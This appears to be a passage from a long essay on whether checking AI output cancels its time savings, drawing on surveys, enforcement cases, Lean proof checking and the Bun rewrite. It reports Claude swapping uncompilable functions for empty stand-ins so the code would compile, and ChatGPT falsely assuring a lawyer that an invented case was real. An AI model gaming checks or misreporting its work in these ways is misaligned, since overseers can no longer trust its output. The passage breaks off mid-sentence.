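If the model is right 80% of the time and the checker corrects half of its errors, checking improves accuracy as long as the checker makes fewer than 12.5% of the right answers wrong. If the model is right 98% of the time, that limit falls to about 1%. Few experts could be sure of staying below it, especially on problems where their own first answers contain subtle errors.

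Experts can still be useful checkers of a strong model, but they should not simply overrule it. In the physics project, a disagreement was a reason to recheck both solutions and keep the one that held up. Experts can also concentrate on the errors that would do the most harm. The inequality counts every error equally, so a doctor who corrects one fatal recommendation but introduces two harmless errors fails the test, even though the doctor is still worth having.

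### Attempts to make reviewers more careful

Warning people that the tool makes mistakes may not be enough. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites an experiment with chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. The doctors in Pakistan were still misled after 20 hours of training, but the trial had no untrained group to compare them with, so the training may have helped somewhat.

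Telling people that a text came from AI changes their judgment, but not in a very useful way. Naito cites experiments in which people rated the same text as less accurate when it was labeled as AI-generated, whether or not it was true, and the physicians who knew the source in Shekar's study reacted similarly. A reviewer who becomes more suspicious of everything will reject more wrong answers but also more right ones, and still needs a way to tell them apart.

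Explanations are supposed to help reviewers notice wrong outputs, but according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, they don't reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in a wrong recommendation. That is unsurprising if the explanation comes from the same model as the answer and is just as fluent. By contrast, reviewers can check a link to the source passage without trusting the model, which may be why such links helped the law students.

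Highlighting the parts that a model is unsure of could also direct a reviewer's attention to errors, but only if the model tends to be unsure when it is wrong. In Ahuja's tests on financial documents, confidence was a weak guide to whether an answer was correct. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* tested three chatbots on 60 questions about Indian contract law and found many wrong verdicts for which the chatbot had rated its confidence at least 9 out of 10. Highlighting would draw the reviewer's attention away from those errors.

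Another idea is to have people answer before they see the AI's answer. Researchers can then measure how far the advice moves them:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{AI's answer} - \text{first answer}}$$

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study of family doctors estimating cancer risk, in which the average weight was about 0.54. A doctor who first estimated a 10% risk and then saw an AI estimate of 30% would typically settle on about 21%. Moving halfway is sensible if the two estimates are independent and equally good. It is too far if the AI is wrong and not far enough if the AI is much better than the doctor. Answering first helps people keep using their own judgment, but it doesn't show them when to trust that judgment.

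Answering first also removes the time saving, because a doctor who works out the diagnosis before looking at the AI's has already done the whole task. A firm could still justify it for a few high-stakes decisions, or for a random sample used to measure how often people and the tool disagree.

Asking experts to slow down and think again has not worked well either. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a trial in which making medical students deliberately question their first diagnosis, a technique called "cognitive forcing", did not reduce errors. An estimated 795,000 Americans a year die or are permanently disabled after diagnostic errors, so even an imperfect second reader could be valuable.

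But as with programs that vote on an answer, a second reader helps only if the two don't fail on the same cases. Suppose that a doctor and a model each get 10% of cases wrong. If their errors are independent, exactly one of them will be wrong in 18% of cases, and their disagreement will show that the case needs another look. Both will be wrong in only 1%. If they always fail on the same patients, both will be wrong in 10% of cases, and the model's agreement will only make the doctor more confident. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* proposes that hospitals audit how much the two sets of errors overlap before relying on either reader to catch the other's mistakes.

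## What workplaces report: surveys, time records and documented failures

Surveys, work records and reports of failures cover people doing their ordinary jobs, whereas experiments on who notices a wrong output use small groups, chosen tasks and planted mistakes. This workplace evidence bears mostly on the fourth premise, that checking uses up the time the tool saves.

Most of the widely quoted figures for the "verification tax" come from surveys, several of them by companies that sell a claimed remedy.

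### Time lost to fixing other people's AI output

Workday's *Beyond Productivity* claims that rework consumes about 37% of the time employees save with AI. Workday sells software for personnel and finance departments. For the report, Hanover Research surveyed 3,200 people online in November 2025, half of them directors or above and half managers or below. All worked full time at organizations with at least $100 million in annual revenue and used AI or encountered it in their daily work.

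Each person estimated how much time AI saved them per week and how much they spent clarifying, correcting or rewriting poor AI output they received from others. They answered in ranges, so Workday took the midpoint of each range, added up the hours, and divided the time lost by the time saved.

The 37% therefore leaves out the time people spend checking the output of their own AI tools, which the fourth premise concerns. It also leaves out time spent reading a colleague's AI output and finding nothing wrong. But people also corrected colleagues' poor work before AI, and Workday did not subtract that time. The true figure for checking could be well above or below 37%.

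Workday also reports that only 14% of employees consistently get a net benefit from AI, which is hard to reconcile with a workforce that keeps 63% of the time it saves. This is probably because Workday sorted people by whether they saved a lot of time or a little, and whether they spent a lot or a little on fixes. Only the group with high savings and little time spent on fixes seems to count as consistently gaining. Somebody who saves three hours a week and loses one to fixes is two hours better off, but could still fall outside that group.

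Some of the comparisons are hard to interpret too. People aged 25 to 34 make up 46% of those with the most rework, but Workday does not give the ages of the whole sample. If they also make up 46% of the sample, they are no more likely than anyone else to be in that group. Workday also writes in one place that 77% of the most burdened users check AI output more rigorously than human work, and in another that 77% check it with "the same or more rigor". The second figure could include people who check both equally and so have no extra work per document.

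In the press release, Workday (2026) blamed the rework on "generic tools". Workday sells specialized tools, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and its description of the method doesn't mention any comparison between the two kinds.

### The "workslop" survey

BetterUp, a coaching company, and the Stanford Social Media Lab surveyed US desk workers in September 2025 about "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but does not help with the task. According to BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork*, 40% of 1,150 workers had received some in the previous month, and each instance took about two hours to deal with. (A longer article on BetterUp's site gives the sample as 1,004 in the text and 1,150 in a chart.)

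*Is there an AI workslop problem?* (Collins, 2025) reproduces the survey question. Respondents had to say whether they had received work that they *believed* was AI-generated and that looked complete but was unhelpful, low in quality, "and/or" seemed to show too little effort. The question added that such work might be too long, hard to read, "fancy", or different in tone from usual. A respondent could therefore count a dull report that a colleague had written by hand. The question would also miss the most dangerous output, which is wrong work that the recipient accepted as right.

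Collins mainly objects that the survey has no comparison with work done without AI. People received bad work before AI, and a colleague who sends careless AI output might have sent careless work anyway. BetterUp also counted bad AI work without asking how often people received good AI work, so its survey cannot show whether AI makes a company lose time overall. Collins also doubts some of the answers, since about 10% of respondents said that receiving workslop made a colleague seem more capable and trustworthy.

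BetterUp offers a partial comparison with work done without AI, which the headline figure leaves out. In *The hidden cost of AI “workslop”*, the average instance of workslop takes 1 hour 51 minutes to deal with, about 20 minutes longer than if the sender had done the work themselves. Jacobs, in *Stop the workslop*, quotes a BetterUp researcher making the same comparison. Somebody would therefore have spent most of that time even without AI.

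This matters for the costs that BetterUp publishes, which are $186 per employee per month and over $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. The two figures fit together only if the $186 applies just to the 40% who received workslop:

$$10{,}000 \times 40\% \times \$186 \times 12 \approx \$8.9\ \text{million}$$

Averaged over everybody, the cost is about $75 per person a month. If the $186 covers the full 1 hour 51 minutes, as BetterUp's wording suggests, the extra 20 minutes account for only about $34 of it, and the yearly cost to the company falls to about $1.6 million. Even that may be too high if the 20 minutes covers only the recipient's time, because the sender presumably saved time by using AI.

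The survey is better evidence that checking can move from one person to another. Respondents received workslop from peers, bosses and people they manage, and 53% admitted that some of what they send may be workslop.

### Finance departments

Finance teams have to be able to defend their figures to auditors, so they are likely to do a lot of checking. In *The Emerging Economics of Agentic AI in the Finance Function*, Permenter and Bindels (2026) report a survey of 2,275 finance leaders by the market research firm IDC. The accounting software company Sage paid for the report. The leaders estimated that checking took 12.9 hours a week on average, and nearly half put it at 15 hours or more.

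The question covered outputs from "AI or automated systems", so some of those hours may have gone on checking ordinary accounting software. Permenter and Bindels also note that respondents could have given either their own time or their team's, and the average doesn't separate the two. For one person, 12.9 hours is about a third of a working week and would be a serious burden, but shared among a team of five it is about two and a half hours each, which might not be.

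IDC also asked how much of the time saved by AI goes on reconstructing how the AI reached its results, such as which data it used and what it assumed. The average was about 26%. Sage and the trade press then turned this figure into two other claims:

- *Finance Leaders say AI ROI is being eroded by trust gaps* (2026), a Sage press release, has 26% of finance leaders saying that the effort of explaining outputs consumes their expected gains.
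- Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* has 26% of respondents saying that such work takes more than a quarter of the gains.

An average loss of 26% is a different finding from 26% of people reporting a loss. Permenter and Bindels's version is the safest to use because it comes with a description of the calculation. The reported make-up of the sample also varies between documents. Permenter and Bindels report that 46% of respondents were in North America, while another Sage release, *Finance Leaders Demand AI Transparency as 71% Reject Unexplained Decisions* (2026), gives the share as 63%.

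That release leads with the finding that 71% of those surveyed would turn down a tool that was right 99% of the time but gave no reasons for its results, then promotes Sage's own AI as explainable. The preference makes some sense, because a finance leader rarely knows that a tool is 99% accurate on the company's own accounts. But a model's explanation can misrepresent how it reached its answer, so a tool could satisfy these leaders without being any easier to check.

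The interviews that accompany the survey are more informative. Finance leaders told IDC they wanted practical aids for review, such as a link from each figure to its source, a list of assumptions and a flag on unusual items. They mostly described results that looked plausible but drew on the wrong data, or scripts that worked for one subsidiary but failed for another, and rarely described dramatic failures. It often took somebody with expertise to notice these errors. This supports the third premise, at least for accounts.

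The leaders had their best early results with repetitive work that has clear rules and is quick to review, such as comparing reports and processing supplier invoices. Only 9.4% expected to deploy fully autonomous AI across their finance operations, while 29.1% planned to automate selected activities. They seem to be applying the break-even formula informally, by choosing work that takes much less time to check than to do.

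### Why the surveys disagree

Accounting Today also reports a survey by Foxit, which sells document software. Executives said AI saved them 4.6 hours a week and that they spent 4 hours 20 minutes validating its output, for a net gain of 16 minutes. Other users reported saving 3.6 hours and spending 3 hours 50 minutes on validation, for a net loss of 14 minutes. Taken at face value, this is the strongest survey evidence for the fourth premise.

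| Survey | What respondents counted as lost time | Share of saved time lost |
|---|---|---|
| IDC for Sage | Working out how the AI reached its results | 26% |
| Workday | Fixing poor AI output received from others | 37% |
| Foxit, executives | Validating AI output | 94% |
| Foxit, other users | Reviewing AI output | 106% |

The spread from 26% to 106% is weak evidence of how burdens differ between workplaces, because the companies measured different things. They also don't specify what "time saved" means. Suppose a report takes five hours by hand, but with AI it takes one hour to draft and two hours to check. An employee could say that AI saved four hours, counting only the draft, or two hours overall. If the employee says two and the survey company then subtracts the two hours of checking, it calculates a net saving of zero instead of two hours. Foxit's near-zero results could come partly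 from such double counting.

In a poll by the accounting software company Insightsoftware, also reported by Accounting Today, 20% of respondents said that checking AI output frequently created extra work, and 63% said it sometimes did. Most still reported saving between one and five hours a week. These surveys all support the claim that checking is common and takes noticeable time, but they cannot establish any particular percentage.

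### What people remember about time saved

METR, which has no AI product to sell, surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. It was unusually careful about the wording of its questions. The median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked instead how much more *valuable* their work had become, the median was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording.

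METR asked respondents about value in three ways. The first question was how many months it would have taken, without AI, to produce work as valuable as last month's. The second was how many copies of the respondent, all without AI, the team would have to hire to replace them. The third asked for a fraction of the value. METR intended the first and third questions to give matching answers, but the answers differed noticeably, which suggests that people find such questions hard.

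Gains in speed and value can differ because AI changes what people choose to do. Suppose a researcher used to spend ten hours on a weekly report. With AI, the report takes eight hours, and the researcher uses the other two to build an interactive chart that would have taken 20 hours by hand. The researcher can truthfully report working three times as fast, because ten hours now produce what would have taken 30. But without AI, the researcher would never have built the chart. If it adds a tenth to the value of the week's work, the researcher produces 1.1 times as much value in the same ten hours.

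Surveys that ask only about hours saved encourage larger estimates, because respondents have to imagine doing this week's tasks without AI, including tasks that were worth doing only because AI made them quick. Every vendor survey described here relies on such estimates for at least part of its result.

People can also be wrong about tasks they would have done anyway. In METR's early-2025 trial, programmers believed that AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. In the 2026 survey, the median estimate was that AI had already made respondents' work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time of that trial. Both results could be right, since they involved different people doing different work, but the trial is a reason to give less weight to the respondents' recollections.

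METR tried to check the most extreme answers, which came from seven respondents who had put their gain in value at ten times or more on at least two questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It was suspicious of another two and lacked the information to judge two more. Only one seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, and METR suspected that this respondent's gain was also more in speed or output than in value.

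METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. METR tentatively suggests that they lowered their estimates because they knew about the earlier trial, though they may also have overcorrected, or their work may suit AI less.

The sample is also a weakness. METR recruited through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its own contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed took part. People who enjoy using AI may have been more willing to answer a long survey about it. About 70% of participants received payment, averaging $200, which may have brought in some who were less keen.

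To gauge the value of AI tools indirectly, METR asked people what they would give up to keep theirs for a month. The median answer was equivalent to 29% of their salary. METR considers this weak evidence because an AI model estimated the salaries, some respondents named more than their whole estimated salary, and employers receive much of the benefit of their staff's work. Still, the result suggests that most respondents didn't feel that checking cancelled out the tools' benefit. METR also asked how people review what their AI tools do, but has not yet analyzed the answers.

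### Records of code and review

Work records don't rely on memory because software logs each change when it happens. Chen and Stratton analyzed records from 718 firms and found that reviews took longer after programmers adopted AI agents, which makes these records the most useful for the fourth premise. The figures AI companies publish about themselves mostly describe how much code AI writes.

The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that AI generated 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% by fall 2025 and 75% by the time the article was published. Google says human developers then review the code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its products in May 2026, and that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024.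 Both companies sell AI coding tools, and neither company's figures include the time people spent on review.

The eightfold increase implies that review has changed. Suppose an engineer spent five hours a week reviewing colleagues' code in 2024. Reviewing eight times as much at the same pace would take 40 hours, a full working week. Engineers must therefore be reviewing faster, reading less of the code or leaving some of the review to machines. If they are reading less, review time could stay flat while more errors get through, so review hours are of little use without a record of later faults.

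Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, an article on the news site Decrypt. Together with the 75% figure, this suggests that AI can write most of a company's code while people stay involved in most of the changes. However, the 75% is a share of the amount of code, while the 88% is a share of the number of changes, and the two figures may not cover the same staff.

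The 88% counts a change as steered whether an engineer typed one sentence of direction or spent a day correcting it, so it doesn't measure the burden of review. People didn't necessarily ignore the other 12%, since somebody may have approved those changes without directing the work.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated the company's AI research from end to end, although it has automated some parts. The fourth premise would predict this, but other explanations also fit. For example, researchers have to wait for experiments to run, and faster coding does not shorten that wait.

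### Purolea and the missing requirement

A documented failure can show how a wrong output got past the people responsible, which surveys and logs rarely show. One example is the FDA's warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a small drug manufacturer in Michigan. According to Manufacturing Chemist, the letter is believed to be the first FDA enforcement action to name misuse of AI as a manufacturing violation.

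FDA investigators inspected Purolea's plant from October 28 to 30, 2025. The company made homeopathic products, including two labeled for relief from shingles and genital herpes. The owner told them that the company used AI agents to help it comply with FDA rules. The agents had written its drug specifications, its procedures, and its master production or control records, which set out how to make and control each product.

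According to FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), dated April 2, the company failed to review these documents for accuracy and compliance with the rules. It also sold its products without first validating its manufacturing process. When investigators pointed this out, the owner replied that they had not known about the requirement because the AI agent "never told" them.

The failure the letter describes most clearly is the omission of a whole stage of the work, process validation. This is a larger omission than the collapsed lung missing from GPT-3's answer about surgery. The letter does not identify a false statement in the AI's documents. Somebody could have read every procedure, found each sentence correct, and still not learned that the law required process validation.

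The FDA's remedy is to require an authorized member of the company's quality unit to review and clear any AI output used for this kind of work. The owner had the authority to do this but not the knowledge, so the remedy would have helped only if the reviewer had compared the documents with the regulations. A human consultant hired to make the company compliant would be expected to raise process validation without being asked, while an AI agent asked to write a set of procedures may write only those procedures.

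The case is weaker evidence about what AI caused. The explanation comes from an owner facing enforcement, and the FDA did not publish the prompts or the agent's replies, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agent left out the requirement or the owner overlooked it. The plant also had much more basic problems. Investigators found insects and filth, and the company released products without testing them for microbes and relied on suppliers' test certificates without establishing that they were reliable. A company run like this might have skipped validation even without AI.

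Purolea told the FDA that it had stopped making drugs. Some of its products were still on the market and within their expiry dates, and the FDA asked the company how it would verify that they met their specifications.

### Invented sources in court and in a government report

Invented citations are the best-known failure of AI output at work. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, a lawyer who used ChatGPT for research cited several court decisions that it had invented. The lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and ChatGPT said yes. A second lawyer signed the brief without reading the decisions. Opposing counsel could not find them, and the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

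Large firms with many layers of review have had the same problem. In April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, a prominent New York law firm, had to answer for invented citations in a court filing. In October 2025, the consultancy Deloitte corrected a report for an Australian government department and agreed to refund part of its roughly A$440,000 fee. The original report cited academic works that did not exist and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment. In the corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used a GPT-4o model in preparing the report.

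Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors in Deloitte's report after seeing an unfamiliar book attributed to a law professor whose field he knew. His expertise made him suspicious, but anybody with a library catalog could have confirmed that the book did not exist. Non-experts could also have confirmed that the decisions cited in *Mata* did not exist. These cases are therefore better evidence of people failing to check than of errors that only an expert could find. When a brief misdescribes a real decision, the error is harder to catch and makes a less striking story, so lists of known failures probably include too few errors of this kind.

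By late 2025, a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin contained more than 500 court cases involving material invented by AI. That is too many to blame on a few careless lawyers, but nobody can turn it into an error rate without knowing how many filings were written with AI's help. If there were 100,000 such filings, 500 failures would be one in 200, and if there were 10 million, one in 20,000. The database also includes only cases in which somebody noticed the invented material, so the count can rise because judges and opposing lawyers have started looking for it, even if lawyers are checking their filings more carefully than before.

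## Checks that do not depend on an expert reading every output

Anyone with a library catalog can expose an invented court decision, and legal training helps little. Other checks also work without an expert reading each result and without anyone having validated the tool that produced it. Few fields can use proof checkers, while random sampling suits almost any work that a firm does in bulk. Checks that cover more of a field's work tend to give less assurance about any single output.

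### Proof checkers

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Factoring 8,051 by hand takes a while, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 × 97 is right, regardless of who or what produced the answer. Proof checkers make mathematical proofs easy to check in a similar way. The prover writes the proof in a formal language, where every step must follow by fixed rules from the axioms or from earlier steps. A small program called the kernel then checks every step and rejects the proof if one fails, so people have to trust the kernel but not the prover. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes Lean, the system most popular with mathematicians, and its shared library, Mathlib, which holds nearly 300,000 theorems.

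On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that there was no paper, only Lean code. The code ran to 17 million lines, so reading it at one line a second without a break would take more than six months.

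Lean's users certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds:

1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
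3. The code proves that exact statement. Two separate tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's version.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, including some from third parties in different programming languages, accepted it.

In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT reports that one checking program, con-leche, finished in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and another, nanoda, took 28 minutes on 80. Sutherland also confirmed that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. Without that check, a prover could cheat by adding the conclusion as an extra axiom. Sutherland used Claude to run these checks, so it matters that others can repeat them. The files are public, and con-leche needs only about 50 GB of memory.

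The first ground still depends on experts. In ordinary notation, the formal statement says that for every complex number $s$,

$$\zeta(s)=0,\quad s\neq -2,-4,-6,\dots,\quad s\neq 1 \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; \operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac12$$

To approve this formal statement, a reader has to know what the zeta function $\zeta$ is, that it equals zero at the negative even numbers for well-understood reasons, and that it has no finite value at 1. If the statement didn't exclude the negative even numbers, it would be false, and Lean would give no warning that it was not the Riemann hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) published the formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* 16 months before the proof, so nobody could have shaped it to suit the proof.

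It is easy to write a formal statement that differs from the intended theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and compiles. In this version, no natural numbers satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ when $n$ is at least 3. This is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number, and $0^3+0^3=0^3$. The mistake would be noticed because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous, because Lean would then accept a proof of the wrong theorem.

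The vetting can also take a lot of work. When Mathlib lacks the necessary definitions, somebody has to write them and somebody else has to check them. According to Xena, the formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. An AI-generated proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully.

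A formal proof can be valid even when the explanation that comes with it is wrong. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a faulty argument that $x^3-x^2-x+1$ is never negative when $x\geq -1$. The claim is true, but the argument factored the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$. This is wrong, since at $x=0$ the expression is 1 and the product is −1. When asked to put this argument into Lean, ChatGPT returned a proof with the correct factors, and Lean accepted it.

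Bastounis and colleagues found subtler mismatches between the paper and the Lean code for OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. For one estimate, the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function and the Lean code needs five. They don't claim that the paper is wrong. Someone who only wants to know whether the main theorem holds can ignore the difference, but a mathematician who borrows the estimate from the paper can't rely on the Lean code to verify it.

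The kernel can also have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem, and Lean's kernel accepted it. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), traces the error to a missing check in the kernel. A week-old copy of nanoda also accepted the false proof, because of an unrelated bug that its developers had just fixed. Lean's team had a fix for the kernel an hour after receiving the bug report.

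Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, took the incident as a reason to doubt second checkers, and knew of no case in which one had caught an error that the main kernel missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI system specialized in cybersecurity had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. People were deliberately looking for these mistakes, so the result doesn't show how often a second checker catches an error in a real proof. But it does make it much less likely that all the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof missed an error in it.

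Proof checking used to take too much work for routine use. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model can use to verify their own results. Even so, fewer than half of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code. Three of the papers without it have since been found to need retraction because of a sign error.

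Outside mathematics and parts of computing, hardly any work can be checked by proving a formal statement. For example, nobody can write "this summary of the contract is fair" as a theorem.

### Tests and reference programs

Much more software has tests than formal specifications. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with an answer set beforehand. If a program already has thorough tests, AI can rewrite it without people having to read every new line.

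The largest well-documented case is Bun, a toolkit for running and building JavaScript programs. Its creator, Sumner, wrote it in the language Zig, and it had crashes and memory leaks of a kind that another language, Rust, mostly prevents. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated all 535,496 lines in 11 days in May 2026. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at list prices, and Sumner thinks the job would have taken three engineers about a year by hand.

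Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried them on three files. Up to 64 copies of Claude then worked on the other files at once, with two more copies reviewing each change. None of the code worked at first. Fixing one structural problem exposed about 16,000 compiler errors. Claude worked through these, then started on the tests. The tests were written in a third language, TypeScript, so the same ones could run on both the old program and the new one. The Linux version had 60,624 tests, containing nearly 1.4 million comparisons. Sumner adopted the new code once every test passed on all six platforms.

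A model can pass a check like this by taking shortcuts. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced some of the functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins. Sumner changed the instructions to stop this. Before adopting the new code, Sumner also confirmed by hand that the tests were running. Someone who looked only at the final "all passed" would not have known if tests had been skipped.

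By July, users and developers had found 19 faults that the port introduced, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For instance, one line both tested a condition and added a file to a list. Zig always runs such a line, but Rust runs it only in the developers' debugging version. In the version that went to users, the file never reached the list, so some web pages stopped updating properly during development. Another fault cut the number of long filenames that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects hit the limit.

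Other tools found different kinds of faults. Random Chaos' *Bun Rust rewrite* describes a bug report, made before the first release, that the new code could read memory it had already freed. The reporter had used Miri, which checks Rust programs for such errors as they run. According to the Rust project's notes, a fault that Miri finds is definitely there, but when it finds none, the user may just need to try more inputs, a limit that applies to all testing. Sumner's team later tested Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files, with 100 billion machine-generated inputs, which led to about 15 fixes.

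Nineteen faults is a good result for a program of this size, especially since the new version also fixed 128 old bugs. But the 3/n rule can't turn 1.4 million passed comparisons into a failure rate, because they aren't a random sample of what users do. The port also took much longer than 11 days to reach most users. Sumner merged the code on May 14, and Bun (2026) announced the stable release on August 20, 14 weeks later. *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, a complaint by a Bun user, Piirainen, lists the promised dates that were missed in between. The release contained many unrelated features, so checking the port accounts for only part of the delay.

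The project still relied on experts. Bun's developers had built up the tests over years. Sumner, who knew the old code intimately, read much of the new code alongside it, though nobody had to read all of the new code.

The old program can also serve as a reference. Engineers feed the same input to both versions and investigate any difference, much as the Csmith study did with compilers. A shared set of tests also lets outsiders compare programs. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) introduced a port of an existing tool that checks TypeScript code for errors, and the port passes all of TypeScript's own conformance tests. Partial scores can show customers which parts of a program to avoid, even if they can't read its code. Bun is meant to replace Node.js, an older program, and its self-reported scores on Node's tests are 349 of 358 for handling files but only 22 of 110 for the debugging interface.

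These methods suit work that has been done before. A new feature has no old version to compare it with. If the same model writes the feature and its tests, the same misunderstanding of the request can end up in both.

### Programs that AI writes once

Many office tasks have clear rules but no tests or earlier program. Suppose a clerk must match 2,000 payments to invoices every month. The clerk could give the list to a chatbot each month and check the matches. At half a minute per match, checking would take nearly 17 hours a month, or 200 hours a year.

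Alternatively, the clerk could ask the chatbot once for a program that does the matching. The program is deterministic, runs without the chatbot and doesn't change when the vendor updates the model. The firm can validate it and put it under change control like any other tool. If an expert spends 8 hours on the rules and their exceptions, and then 2 minutes on each of 300 test payments, validation takes 18 hours, which the firm recovers by the second month. Even if all 300 tests pass, the error rate could still be as high as 1%, or 20 payments a month, so the program should also check that the matched amounts add up to the bank's total.

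Lean now includes a much more demanding example, a checker called con-leche that Claude wrote. Con-leche was one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof, which Claude had helped to find. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that Claude also produced a proof that con-leche is consistent, under heavy supervision from the Lean developer Joachim Breitner. Lean's official kernel checked that proof, so nobody has to take Claude's word for either the checker or the Riemann proof.

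The consistency proof doesn't cover the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, which has a different compiler, and proved that the translation follows the same method. A false proof would probably pass both versions only if the two compilers had matching faults.

When Sutherland tried the copies of these two checkers that came with Lean, both declined the Riemann proof because it used a construction they didn't support. A newer version of con-leche then accepted it. When a program stops at an input outside its scope, its failure is visible. The clerk should ask for the same behavior, so that the program sets aside a payment covering three invoices in two currencies instead of guessing.

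Someone has to know those exceptions exist. Some finance leaders IDC interviewed had scripts that worked for one subsidiary but failed for another. The approach also works only for tasks that people can reduce to rules. A program can count a drug company's deviations at each site, but it can't easily decide which ones are serious.

### Looking up quotations and citations

Work that can't be reduced to rules often still relies on documents, and a simple program can check part of how it uses them. The user asks the model to support every claim with an exact quotation and its location. The program then searches the document for each quotation, ignoring differences in spacing, and flags any it can't find. It also looks up cited cases and books in a catalog. These checks can run on every output at almost no cost, and they would have flagged the invented sources in *Mata v. Avianca* and Deloitte's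 report.

A quotation can be real and still not support the claim. Suppose a summary says that a tenant may leave after a year and quotes the lease as saying "the tenant may terminate after twelve months", but the sentence in the lease continues "with the landlord's written consent". A search for the quotation would still find it. The search would also not reveal that the summary left out a rent increase, because a missing claim has no quotation to look up. The share of cited passages that occur in the source, which was about 95% in Ahuja's self-checking setup, is therefore weak evidence of how many claims are right.

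OpenAI's mathematics papers give some idea of how wide this gap can be, although the supporting material there was code. According to Xena, 290 of the results came with Lean code, but in about 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. In one paper, OpenAI claims to settle a conjecture in algebra open since 1960, but the code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code did more, but a reader who confirmed only that it existed and compiled would have drawn the wrong conclusion about roughly one result in eight.

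Someone still has to compare the claim with the passage, though they do not always need to be an expert. The law students in the default-judgment trial did this well for facts such as dates and balances. But deciding whether a table of survival rates supports a claim about a cancer drug requires someone who understands survival statistics.

### Second models as critics

A second AI model can look for errors that a text search can't, even in work with no sources. The usual method is to give it the output and whatever material the writer had, and tell it to find mistakes. In the Bun port, the reviewing copies of Claude saw only the changed code, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. One noticed that a change, which had compiled and looked plausible, released memory that another component was still using.

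Sumner doesn't say what share of errors the reviewers caught, but two of them had examined every line, so they evidently missed most or all of the 19 faults that surfaced later. Litvak measured the catch rate using planted errors, and the best AI reviewer found 71% of them. Doctors and radiologists did worse when a trusted tool misled them, but the tasks are too different for a fair comparison. Planted errors may also be easier to find than the ones models make.

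Using several critics helps only to the extent that they miss different errors, and some errors got past all of Litvak's reviewers. A critic is most likely to miss the writer's errors when it is a copy of the writer, as it was for Bun. Both could easily misread code that means one thing in Zig and another in Rust. Shared mistakes also sometimes got past the *VeriHarness* checker.

Letting a model revise its work until the critic accepts it creates a further problem. Suppose that the writer gets a particular question wrong on every attempt, and that the critic has a 29% chance of missing the error each time, which would match Litvak's best reviewer. The chance that a wrong answer gets through within five attempts is

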